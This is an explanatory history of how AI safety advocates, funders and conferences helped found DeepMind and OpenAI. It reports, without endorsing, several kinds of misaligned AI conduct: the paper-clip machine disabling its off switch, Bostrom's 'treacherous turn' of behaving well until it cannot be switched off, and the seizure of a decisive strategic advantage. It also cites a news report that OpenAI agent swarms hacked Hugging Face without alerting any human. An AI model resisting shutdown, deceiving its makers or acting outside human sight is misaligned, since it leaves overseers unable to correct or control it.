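# The AI safety community's role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

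## Who were the people worried about AI, and what is the charge against them?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are three of the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. All three have roots in a small circle of people who believed that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, including human extinction. Some of these people founded the companies, while others gave money, made introductions or took jobs there. The "AI safety community" is the people and groups who work on, fund or argue for preventing such a catastrophe. Their worry is now close to the companies' official position. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest of the safety groups) noted in a January 2024 strategy update that the chief executives of all three had signed a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics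 conclude from this history that the people most afraid of the technology helped to bring it about sooner.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and it now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. A nonprofit foundation still controls the company, while Microsoft, other investors and employees hold most of the shares. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic belongs to its founders, staff and outside investors, including Amazon and Google.

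### Why some people expected AGI to be dangerous

The worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do practically any cognitive task a human can do. This worry is older than any of the groups. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote about the moral consequences of automation in 1960, and to the statistician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In such an explosion, a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and so on. Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to stay under control.

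Most of the argument since then has been about that proviso. The Future of Life Institute, another safety group, published a short profile, *MIRI* (2015), in which two MIRI staff members, Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares, explained the problem using the example of a robot that makes paper clips. A human manager knows without being told not to risk the employees' lives or strip-mine the planet for metal. The robot doesn't, and Soares points out that its programmers cannot list every exception in advance. They cannot count on the off switch either, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that it makes no paper clips while it is off, and would probably disable the switch. The machine needs neither malice nor consciousness to behave this way. Researchers use the word "alignment" for the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Open Philanthropy, the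 largest donor to AI safety work, was also concerned that progress might be surprisingly rapid and leave society underprepared.

Many informed people reject the argument, or at least its priority. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions from September 2026, describes an "AI ethics" camp, with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru as a notable voice. Some of its members think that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already does. Another camp regards AI as a normal technology. Recent events have made the fear of uncontrolled systems less hypothetical. The same guide reports that swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human, though this is far from extinction. The disagreement matters to everything that follows because the charge against the safety community assumes, as the community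 does, that AGI is especially dangerous, and there is much less reason to regret its early arrival if it isn't.

### An institute founded to build AI

The oldest of the groups originally aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI, the opposite of its aim now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a largely self-educated writer on AI who was then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (renamed MIRI in 2013) in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, internet entrepreneurs who provided its first money. Earlier that year Yudkowsky had announced *The Plan to Singularity*, a plan to use open-source AI development to reach the singularity, the expected moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, with a target date of 2010.

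The new institute kept to this manifesto. In September 2000 a member of a mailing list asked whether the institute meant to do research on the coming singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky (2000) replied in *Simplify! A modest proposal*: "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." MIRI has since explained that its founders assumed greater-than-human intelligence would bring greater-than-human morality, so they thought the sooner such a machine arrived, the better.

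One piece of evidence seems to conflict with this account. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the mission on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for benevolent. He was certainly working on the question by 2001, when his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the design features that a benevolent machine would need (Yudkowsky, 2001). He probably noticed the problem well before he let it change his plans, and for about two years he treated friendliness as one more thing to build while still wanting to build AI quickly.

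By his own account, Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes him looking back at his AI proposals of 1997 and realising what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. He writes that he had acknowledged the danger in the abstract without believing that failure could really happen. He now concluded that he had to stop and admit that he was not ready to write code. This is a memoir, written six years later by the person whose judgement is in question, and it makes a good story. However, the messages of 2000 support the unflattering part of it, and MIRI dates its own turn to alignment to around 2003.

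The essay also argues against a claim Yudkowsky had once made himself, that anyone who delays to work on safety will lose to projects that do not care about safety at all. He answered that even the best project available can kill everyone if it is not good enough.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, disagreed in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He called it risky to try to solve friendliness before building a powerful AGI. He thought that somebody working without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected friendliness to take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so a group working in Yudkowsky's order would be unlikely to build one first. Another reader replied that there is no point in getting there faster unless you know that your plan leads somewhere good. Both positions recur in the arguments over all three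 labs, where much more money is involved.

The institute, though, wanted to build AGI properly rather than stop everyone from building it. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Muehlhauser, by then its director, says he is less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should try to build a Friendly AI itself, and describes new wording in the bylaws as a compromise between them. That October, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told potential donors that civilisation was not handling the friendliness of AI on its own, "so our mission: just go do it". MIRI spent these years on mathematics and never built a frontier model. But the argument that AI is dangerous, so the right people had better build it, was familiar in the community before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. MIRI came only much later to its present demand that AI development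 stop altogether until someone has solved alignment.

The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and that winter the investor Peter Thiel led a drive that matched donations up to $100,000. From 2006 it ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference for AI researchers, futurists and interested members of the public. DeepMind's founders attended in 2010.

### Oxford, the forum and the donors

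The second group was academic. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, two years after introducing the paper-clip machine in a paper on the ethics of advanced AI. The journalist Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, credits the institute with giving the world the concept of existential risk, a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. According to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, Elon Musk was among its funders. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. In its farewell statement, it said that leading AI labs, governments and nonprofits were now working on topics once confined to the margins of a single philosophy department. The institute counted this as a success,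 but whether it was one in the case of the labs is close to the question at issue.

LessWrong was a public web forum that Yudkowsky launched in 2009. It grew out of the long series of posts on reasoning, morality, decision theory and AI that he had published on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. The forum made no grants and ran no laboratory. It mattered because many readers first encountered the case for AI risk there, and some of them went on to work on the problem.

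Larger sums came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. It first concentrated on global poverty, but many of its members came to think that preventing human extinction would do more good. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) describes groups that shared people and resources easily because nobody was committed to a single cause. It gives the example of Muehlhauser, who had just left MIRI for the Open Philanthropy Project. This was an offshoot of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and got most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

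The MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the last of these groups, the Future of Life Institute, in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Tallinn was already one of the main funders of the earlier groups. The institute was especially good at bringing safety advocates together with established AI researchers and rich sympathisers.

These organisations were tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million, about five years of the two older groups' combined spending. Organisations of that size could not have paid for an AI lab. If they helped to found one, it must have been mainly through ideas, introductions and people, along with the private fortunes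 of a few supporters.

### Who counts as part of the community?

Nobody disputes that Yudkowsky and Bostrom belong, but the definition is harder to apply to those supporters. Thiel was a key funder of the early groups, but he was also a venture capitalist looking for returns, and his giving in the area seems to have stopped after 2015. Musk paid for safety research, co-founded OpenAI and later started his own AI company, xAI. Altman spoke publicly about the dangers of AI and signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but he also wanted to move fast. Timelines Wiki notes that some people saw the failed attempt to remove him from OpenAI that November as a defeat for AI safety. All three men shared some of the worry, but each also had other reasons for what he did, including profit, rivalry and excitement about what AI could do.

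Current labels do not settle who the people worried about AI were. Texas Public Radio separates "safetyists", who do research and campaign, from effective altruists, who mostly provide funds, but it lists Yudkowsky under the altruists, though he has spent twenty-five years on research and campaigning. Donors and labs also overlap. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Meanwhile, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has helped set up a political fund that campaigns against supporters of AI regulation.

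A sensible definition of the AI safety community includes founders and investors who gave worry about AI as a reason for acting. Counting only the staff and donors of safety groups would make the community seem to have had almost no part in founding the companies, while counting every technologist who ever voiced a fear of AI would blame it for the actions of people with little connection to it. How much the worry influenced the founders and investors is a separate question. Private letters and decisions that required sacrifice are better evidence of this than speeches, because talk of safety can help a founder recruit staff and raise money.

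### The charge

In its strongest form, the charge is that people who feared AGI spread the idea that it was possible, fairly near and more important than anything else. They introduced founders to investors, gave money and labour, and justified building AGI by arguing that someone was going to do it, so careful people should get there first. The resulting labs drew talent and capital into the field and started a race, in which each lab moves faster, or spends less on safety, for fear that another will be first. Critics conclude that the world has dangerous AI earlier than it otherwise would, with less time to learn how to control it, and that the safety work done along the way has not made up for this.

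That is really four claims, and a reasonable person could accept some of them and reject the rest.

1. Safety concern was a real cause of the labs' founding. Sincere fear on a founder's part is not enough to show this. At least one of the labs would have to have started later, or smaller, or not at all, if nobody involved had been worried.
2. The labs brought frontier AI sooner. This depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in their absence. If Google's other researchers or some ordinary start-up would have reached the same point in the same year, there was no acceleration, whatever the founders' motives.
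3. The people involved could have known. The test is what they could see at the time, without the benefit of hindsight. Legg and Yudkowsky were already at odds in 2008 over whether to hurry, which shows that the question had been raised. It does not show that anyone could have predicted the answer.
4. The safety gained does not make up for the time lost. On one side are the research, the trained staff and the influence over policy that the labs made possible; on the other, the months or years by which AI came early. No common unit exists for comparing them, and the value of a lost year depends on what safety researchers would have done with it.

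A critic needs all four to blame the community. Someone who thinks the founders acted reasonably on what they knew can still believe that they made matters worse, and regret that the labs were founded, without condemning them.

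## How did the Singularity Summit help DeepMind get started?

Shane Legg was DeepMind's link to the people worried about AI. In 2008 he had told Yudkowsky that it was risky to try to solve friendliness before building a powerful AGI. His co-founder Demis Hassabis supplied most of the ambition and did most of the selling, but Legg knew the Singularity Institute, and the two of them were able to reach their first investor through its annual conference.

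### Legg's thesis and his idea for a fund

Legg grew up in New Zealand, trained in mathematics and worked as a software engineer, mostly for American companies specialising in AI, according to a notice on the events site Upcoming for one of his talks (2009). In 2003 he went back to university for a doctorate under Marcus Hutter, who had devised a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. He defended his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in Lugano, Switzerland, in June 2008.

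Hutter's model, AIXI, merges two older theories, as the abstract in USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the university's announcement of the defence, explains. One is Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far and gives the shorter programs more weight. The other is sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions whose rewards may come much later. AIXI considers every program that might be generating its surroundings, weights each one by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, because it needs infinite computation. Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to define a measure of intelligence:

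Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. An agent scores highly by doing well in many environments, and simpler environments count more. AIXI has the highest possible score, and humans have no special place on the scale. This measure gave Legg a precise way to say that a machine could be far more intelligent than any person, at a time when most AI researchers avoided the subject.

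The Singularity Institute gave Legg a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars after he completed his doctorate. The prize was too small to fund much research, but it shows that the institute and Legg were interested in each other two years before DeepMind existed.

Legg disagreed with the institute about how to make AGI safe. In a 2009 post on his blog about how to fund safe AGI, he wrote that the institute seemed to him to consider AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct system, could produce anything safe. He thought that "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" was almost certain to fail. He suggested that an AGI safety organisation should instead act like a venture capital company, backing several promising teams, dropping those that made no progress and picking up new ones with new ideas. General ideas about safety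 would develop in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the organisation would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

The proposal has an advantage over the institute's approach because safety researchers would eventually have an actual design to work on, and nobody would have to guess in advance which design that would be. Its weakness is that most of the safety work would start only when a team was close to success, after the fund had spent years rewarding whichever teams moved fastest. It also depends on the organisation noticing serious progress in time and still being able to tell the leading team what to do. The institute never became such a fund, though there was some interest in one among its followers. One LessWrong reader, who had savings to invest in friendly AGI and could find nowhere to put them, suggested a pooled fund for small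 investors, with the institute rating projects for safety.

By then, Legg was also warning about AGI in public. On Halloween 2009 he spoke at Birkbeck College in London to UKH+, a society that supports using technology to enhance human abilities. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, counted 50 people in the audience and thought the last slide, a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, deserved a lot of attention. In an interview two years later, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century and spoke of a possible arms race.

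Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London when he met Hassabis there in 2009, according to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, had wanted to build AI since his teens, when he wrote a best-selling computer game. He had later run a games studio that failed, and then taken a doctorate in neuroscience. In his 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", in a passage quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*. Mallaby adds that Hassabis did share one of its assumptions, that AI would be safest if a single group built it. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother and had started a telephone helpline for young Muslims. Neither Hassabis nor Suleyman needed the institute to give them the idea of an AI company, but by the summer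 of 2010 the three founders needed money.

### The conference

The Singularity Institute founded the Summit in 2006 with Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expects superhuman machine intelligence and mostly looks forward to it. The first took place at Stanford University. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, about 25 speakers appeared over two days, usually before more than 800 people. Later Summits alternated between New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and MIRI eventually sold the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, according to Timelines Wiki.

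The Summits covered many subjects besides the dangers of AI. Nick Bostrom spoke about existential risks from AI at the first one, and Yudkowsky spoke most years. The 2010 programme also had talks on the intelligence of animals, mice that regrow tissue and the future of energy, as well as one by James Randi, a stage magician famous for debunking psychics. The mood was closer to excitement than to alarm. This matters for the charge against the safety community, because a conference of pure enthusiasts could have brought the same people together. But the institute had turned to the problem of making AI friendly about three years before the first Summit, so an organisation worried about AI ran the conference from the start.

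The Summit was unusual in attracting a rich technology investor, Thiel, who already took AGI seriously. He had spoken there in 2007 on financial markets and the singularity, and in 2009 on macroeconomics and the singularity. Legg also had contacts there, as his two thesis advisers, Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, both spoke at the 2009 Summit in New York. The network outlasted DeepMind's founding. Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, spoke at the 2012 Summit while on a Thiel fellowship for young people.

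### August 2010

Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco. Hassabis's talk was titled *Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI*. A profile on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' website describes him walking to the podium as if trying to control his nerves. When he said he would discuss different approaches to building AGI, he stopped before saying "AGI". His hesitation is understandable, because using the term could still damage a researcher's reputation.

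Legg spoke about universal measures of intelligence, the subject of his thesis. He described a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, that would score programs automatically. An investor's blog post from that week, *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), called Legg's talk the most interesting of the conference. Legg also sat on a panel about narrow and general intelligence with Yudkowsky, the psychologist John Tooby and Ben Goertzel, who ran an open-source AGI project.

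Published accounts agree on the outline of what happened next but differ on the details. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI industry, report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house, where Hassabis saw a chessboard in the living room and realised he was in luck. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and talked to him about chess, and that Thiel invited him to the house the following day, where Hassabis made his real pitch. Mallaby did not mention Yudkowsky there, but according to a *Book Review* of his biography on the blog Millicosm, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to Thiel.

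A short conversation about chess one day and a proper pitch the next would fit all of these versions, and people often confuse a conference with the parties around it after more than a decade. Yudkowsky's part is fairly well supported, because it appears in both the newspaper's account and the review of Mallaby's book, although the two journalists may well have heard it from the same people.

Hassabis told Metz and his colleagues that he had prepared his approach to Thiel for a year, and that he had counted on chess as his "unique hook" because he knew Thiel loved the game. He has said that he expected to get about a minute of Thiel's time, so he began by talking about why chess is such a good game and left the company for later. His explanation was the tension between the bishop and the knight. Neither piece is clearly stronger, because the bishop covers long diagonals while the knight can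 reach squares that a given bishop never will. Thiel, a strong player, had not thought of it that way and wanted to hear more.

Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, agreed to invest £1.4 million, and he became DeepMind's first major investor. Accounts differ on the dollar amount. Metz and colleagues give roughly $2.25 million, Mallaby said two million, and one conversion is as low as $1.85 million. The highest figure is probably the best one, since a pound was worth between $1.55 and $1.60 in the second half of 2010. Mallaby also said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Thiel got 50% of the company for this money, a price Mallaby called derisively small. Thiel also wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, but Hassabis talked him out of it.

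By then, the founders were using a version of the argument that careful people should build AGI. Metz and his colleagues write that the founders wholeheartedly believed understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Suleyman told the newspaper he saw no contradiction in this, because the goal was to reduce the technology's downsides rather than stop its development.

### The other investors

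DeepMind raised money in three main rounds before Google bought it in January 2014. The sums below are those that have become public.

| Investor | When | Sum or stake |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel and Founders Fund | First round, 2010 | £1.4 million, reportedly for half the company |
| Founders Fund | Third round | $9.2 million |
| Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing | Third round | $13.6 million |
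| Jaan Tallinn's investment fund | Second and third rounds | About 1% of the company in the end |
| Elon Musk | About 2012 or later | 505,051 shares |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | Date not known | 13,126 shares |

The share counts come from a Business Insider article that Pulse republished. Other reports put the total raised at more than $50 million. If that is right, over $20 million must have come from the second round or from investors missing from the table.

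Tallinn is the clearest example of an investor who was worried about AI. He was already funding safety groups, and he spoke at the 2011 and 2012 Summits. Histories of the period sometimes name him alongside Thiel as DeepMind's funder. When a LessWrong writer did so, Tallinn replied that the sentence was "moderately misleading", because his fund had not taken part in the first round. It invested in the second and third and ended up with about 1%. At the $650 million Google paid, that stake would have been worth about $6.5 million, which was a lot compared with a safety group's budget at the time but too little to have given him much control over the company. DeepMind would also have existed without him, because it was already running on Thiel's money before his fund invested.

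Musk had mixed motives. He met Hassabis about two years after the Summit, at a conference organised by Founders Fund, which had also invested in Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Over a later lunch in the SpaceX cafeteria, Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars so that humanity could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed the colonists there. Metz and his colleagues write that Musk had never thought of this and was speechless. He soon invested in DeepMind, breaking an informal rule against putting money into companies he did not run. In their account, he wanted to be closer to the creation of the technology. Mallaby, less charitably, attributes Musk's later attempt to buy the whole company to a wish to be the dominant industrialist of the century. Musk may have felt both fear and ambition, since someone who fears a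 technology and is used to running things may well conclude that he ought to be involved in it.

Thiel's motives are less clear. He had given money to the Singularity Institute and helped found its conference, so he knew the arguments about danger, but the recorded reasons for this investment concern returns. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because backing it was so clearly contrarian. Mallaby has also given much of the credit to Thiel's partner Luke Nosek, who joined DeepMind's board. Shortform's (2026) summary of an interview with Mallaby describes Nosek championing the investment when most people saw AI as a dead end, and Thiel encouraging his partners to make such bets. There is no sign that either man invested to make AI safer.

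According to the same review, Thiel had decided by late 2012 not to invest more in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012, and it does sound odd for a company with no revenue. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Thiel's partners wanted to know where the product was. Hassabis answered that he was making the biggest invention in the history of humanity, and that it was strange to ask what the product would be.

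The founders had hoped to raise $65 million in the third round with Founders Fund as the lead investor. When the fund declined to lead, they had to turn to Horizons Ventures, whose founder, Solina Chau, had met Hassabis in 2012 and liked the science. Founders Fund still contributed $9.2 million, but the round closed at just over $25 million, and the shortfall helped push the founders towards the sale to Google.

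As far as anyone can tell, Chau invested out of commercial and scientific interest. Hinton's holding was tiny, and his reasons are not on record. The investors who gave worry about AI as a reason seem to have supplied only a small part of DeepMind's money, and none of its initial funding. The Singularity Institute invested nothing, but it provided a stage and an introduction before any of the large investments were made.

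### How much was the introduction worth?

Mallaby thinks everything depended on Thiel. He says Hassabis had "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI start-up whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. But Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, and successful founders tend to remember their odds as long. The terms of the deal are better evidence than memory. If Thiel really got half the company for £1.4 million, he valued it at £2.8 million. Founders seldom give up that much in a first round, and Hassabis, who had already sold games to publishers and hired dozens of people, would probably not have accepted these terms if he had a better offer. A DeepMind spokesperson later said that the founders always held a majority on the board, so they kept control even on these terms.

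The funding climate also supports Mallaby's account. AI researchers had been promising human-level machines for half a century and had not come close, so few investors wanted to hear the promise again. London was a particularly bad place to raise money. When Hassabis tried to do so for his games studio in the late 1990s, one self-described venture capitalist gave him lunch and too much to drink, then offered him a job as a currency trader. Conditions had improved by 2010, but Hassabis still thought it worth spending a year preparing for a short conversation in California.

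Other AGI projects were also short of money. Goertzel spoke at every Summit from 2007 to 2010, so he had at least as good a chance as Hassabis to impress Thiel. He wrote on his blog that people often asked him what it would take to make fast progress, and that his answer, a properly funded team, had hardly changed in five years. Meanwhile, his company, Novamente, funded a small amount of work on his AGI project with its earnings from practical applications. An introduction at the Summit was evidently not enough to get a lab funded. Hassabis also had a record in games and neuroscience, and a gift for persuasion that led colleagues at his first company to call him the Jedi.

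Yudkowsky's introduction probably mattered less than the institute and its conference. Hassabis had already decided to approach Thiel, Legg knew people at the institute, and both were speaking at a conference that Thiel had co-founded, so someone else would probably have introduced them without Yudkowsky. But without the institute and its conference, two researchers in London would have had no obvious way to reach Thiel. Thiel might also have had less reason to listen if he hadn't spent years among people who treated AGI as a serious prospect.

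Most of the possible replacements for Thiel had ties to him. Musk met Hassabis through Thiel's fund. Tallinn belonged to the same circle of donors and might have invested earlier if the founders had approached him, but he showed no interest in the first round. Chau came from outside that circle, but she met Hassabis only when DeepMind had two years of work to show. A university could have employed Hassabis and Legg, as University College London already had, but it probably would not have paid for the fifty or so researchers they had assembled by 2013.

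Prospects for AI researchers improved in the autumn of 2012, for reasons unrelated to the Summit. Hinton and two of his students in Toronto published a neural network that recognised everyday objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind then bid for the three of them. DeepMind dropped out early, and Google won at $44 million, about twenty times what Thiel had put into DeepMind two years before. After that auction, Hassabis and Legg could very likely have found a backer, or a well-paid job at one of the bidders, without the Singularity Institute's help. The Summit therefore probably brought DeepMind's founding forward by about two years, giving the founders time to build a team before the large companies started competing for the same people. Whether those two years affected when frontier AI arrived depends on what the rest of the field would have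 done in the meantime.

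## What did Superintelligence and the Puerto Rico conference contribute to OpenAI?

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the argument that AGI could destroy humanity still circulated mostly on LessWrong, at the Summits and in a few offices in Oxford and Berkeley. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published that summer, brought it to the general public. Elon Musk, who admired the book, later went to a private conference in Puerto Rico, where people who feared AGI met many of those trying to build it. Seventeen months after the book was published, Musk and Sam Altman, another of its admirers, announced OpenAI.

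### The argument of the book

Bostrom begins *Superintelligence* with a fable. Some sparrows decide that an owl could help them build nests and look after their young, so they set out to find an owl's egg. One sparrow objects that they should learn to tame an owl first. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough, and that they can work out the taming afterwards. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to the sparrow who objected.

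Bostrom's argument starts by defining superintelligence. Fitch restates the definition in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom, as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in almost every field that matters. Bostrom then takes up I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He does not claim to know when machines will reach human level, but he thinks they could go far beyond it soon afterwards, perhaps within months or even days. If they do, nobody will have time to correct a mistake.

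Next he argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. (The founders of the Singularity Institute had assumed in 2000 that intelligence would bring good goals with it.) Like the paper-clip robot, a machine with almost any final goal would have reason to stay switched on, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources. Harmless behaviour in the laboratory would not show that a machine was safe. A machine that understood its position would behave well while it was weak enough for its makers to turn it off, and might stop behaving well once they couldn't. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".

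Finally, Bostrom argues that if the intelligence explosion is fast, the leading project may get so far ahead that no rival, including any government, can stop it. He calls this a decisive strategic advantage. Whoever holds it, whether the project's owners or the machine itself, could determine the future of the world.

In his argument about goals, Bostrom warns against building superintelligence before we know how to control it, just as the sparrows in his fable should leave the egg alone until they know how to tame an owl. His argument about strategic advantage gives readers a reason to care who builds it first, and those who trust themselves more than their rivals can easily take it as a reason to hurry. Bostrom does not draw that conclusion, and it doesn't follow, because if a team finishes first but can't control its machine, the machine gets the advantage.

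Finishing first helps only if a team is more likely than its rivals to keep control of its machine, and if racing does not erase that advantage. Suppose a careful team has a 40% chance of keeping control and a careless team has a 10% chance. If the careful team has to skip tests to finish first, and this lowers its chance to 15%, its entry raises the overall chance of control from 10% to 15%. But if it wins only half the time, and the competition rushes the careless team until that team's chance falls to 5%, the overall chance is 10%, the same as if the careful team had never entered.

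Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains very little that encourages a reader to start a lab. Bostrom advised speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones and having projects collaborate, partly because projects in a race would be tempted to skimp on safety. He also proposed that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Ben Goertzel, who had spent years looking for money to build AGI, disliked the book. In an essay also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) read Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps its restriction to a small set of researchers with government approval. This opponent's summary is blunter than the book, but it fairly reflects the direction of Bostrom's thinking.

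AI researchers were mostly unimpressed by *Superintelligence*. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reports that many prominent researchers found his basic views implausible or thought them a distraction, at a time when AI could barely guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, complained that people formed opinions on the subject too quickly and kept bringing up science fiction. But Brundage (2015) praised the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review in the journal *Futures*, and later worked on policy at OpenAI.

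### Two readers

Musk had been worried about AI since his lunch with Hassabis at SpaceX, but *Superintelligence* seems to have prompted him to say so in public. In early August 2014, about a month after the book came out in Britain, he recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. On 24 October, answering a question about AI at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) symposium, he said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". Neuron Makers' *Anti-hype* opens its chapter on the origins of OpenAI with this quotation. Musk added that he was increasingly inclined to favour some national or international regulatory oversight.

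Altman, then president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, left a fuller record in two blog posts of early 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he writes that a superhuman machine need not be evil to kill everyone. It might be indifferent to people and wipe them out while pursuing another goal that needed the same resources, much as people wash their hands without malice towards bacteria. He adds that some goals, such as self-preservation, could clearly benefit from there being no humans. These arguments are close to Bostrom's, as Altman acknowledges, and he calls *Superintelligence* excellent and the best thing he had seen on the topic.

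In the sequel, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably still decades away, but he wanted the American government and all others to regulate its development. He suggested that regulators should be able to observe progress, and that developers should have to take precautions such as working on isolated computers. This was unusual enough from a Silicon Valley investor to make news. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* pointed out that he generally thinks technology gets too much regulation, and that his post followed recent remarks by Musk and Bill Gates. Dataconomy ran a story on 6 March 2015 with a less respectful headline, *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon*.

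In the passage of the second post that matters most for what came later, Altman wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happens with the first such machine will probably be very important. This is Bostrom's argument about strategic advantage with an added assumption. Altman shared Bostrom's worry about whether anyone could control the machine, but he also assumed that there were good guys who ought to go faster, without saying who they were.

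Both men were asking for regulation in this period, and neither was publicly proposing a lab. Altman's posts are better evidence of his motives than most public statements, since he wrote them before he had a lab to staff or finance. At the end of the second post, he thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese internet company Baidu. The others included Luke Muehlhauser, the director of MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. So by March 2015 Altman was already taking comments from people in the AI safety community, and he does not appear to have needed a conference to meet them.

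*Superintelligence* gave Musk and Altman a respectable argument, from the Oxford professor Nick Bostrom, that the first superhuman machine might determine the future. They accepted its point about the importance of being first more readily than its advice to wait. It would be an overstatement to say that the book caused OpenAI, since Musk already feared AI before reading it and Altman may well have come to his fear by other routes.

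### Three days in San Juan

The Future of Life Institute held its conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the aim was to find research directions that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Jaan Tallinn, the institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk funded and organised it. The scientific committee brought together people who seldom agreed, including all three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had come to think that AGI was dangerous.

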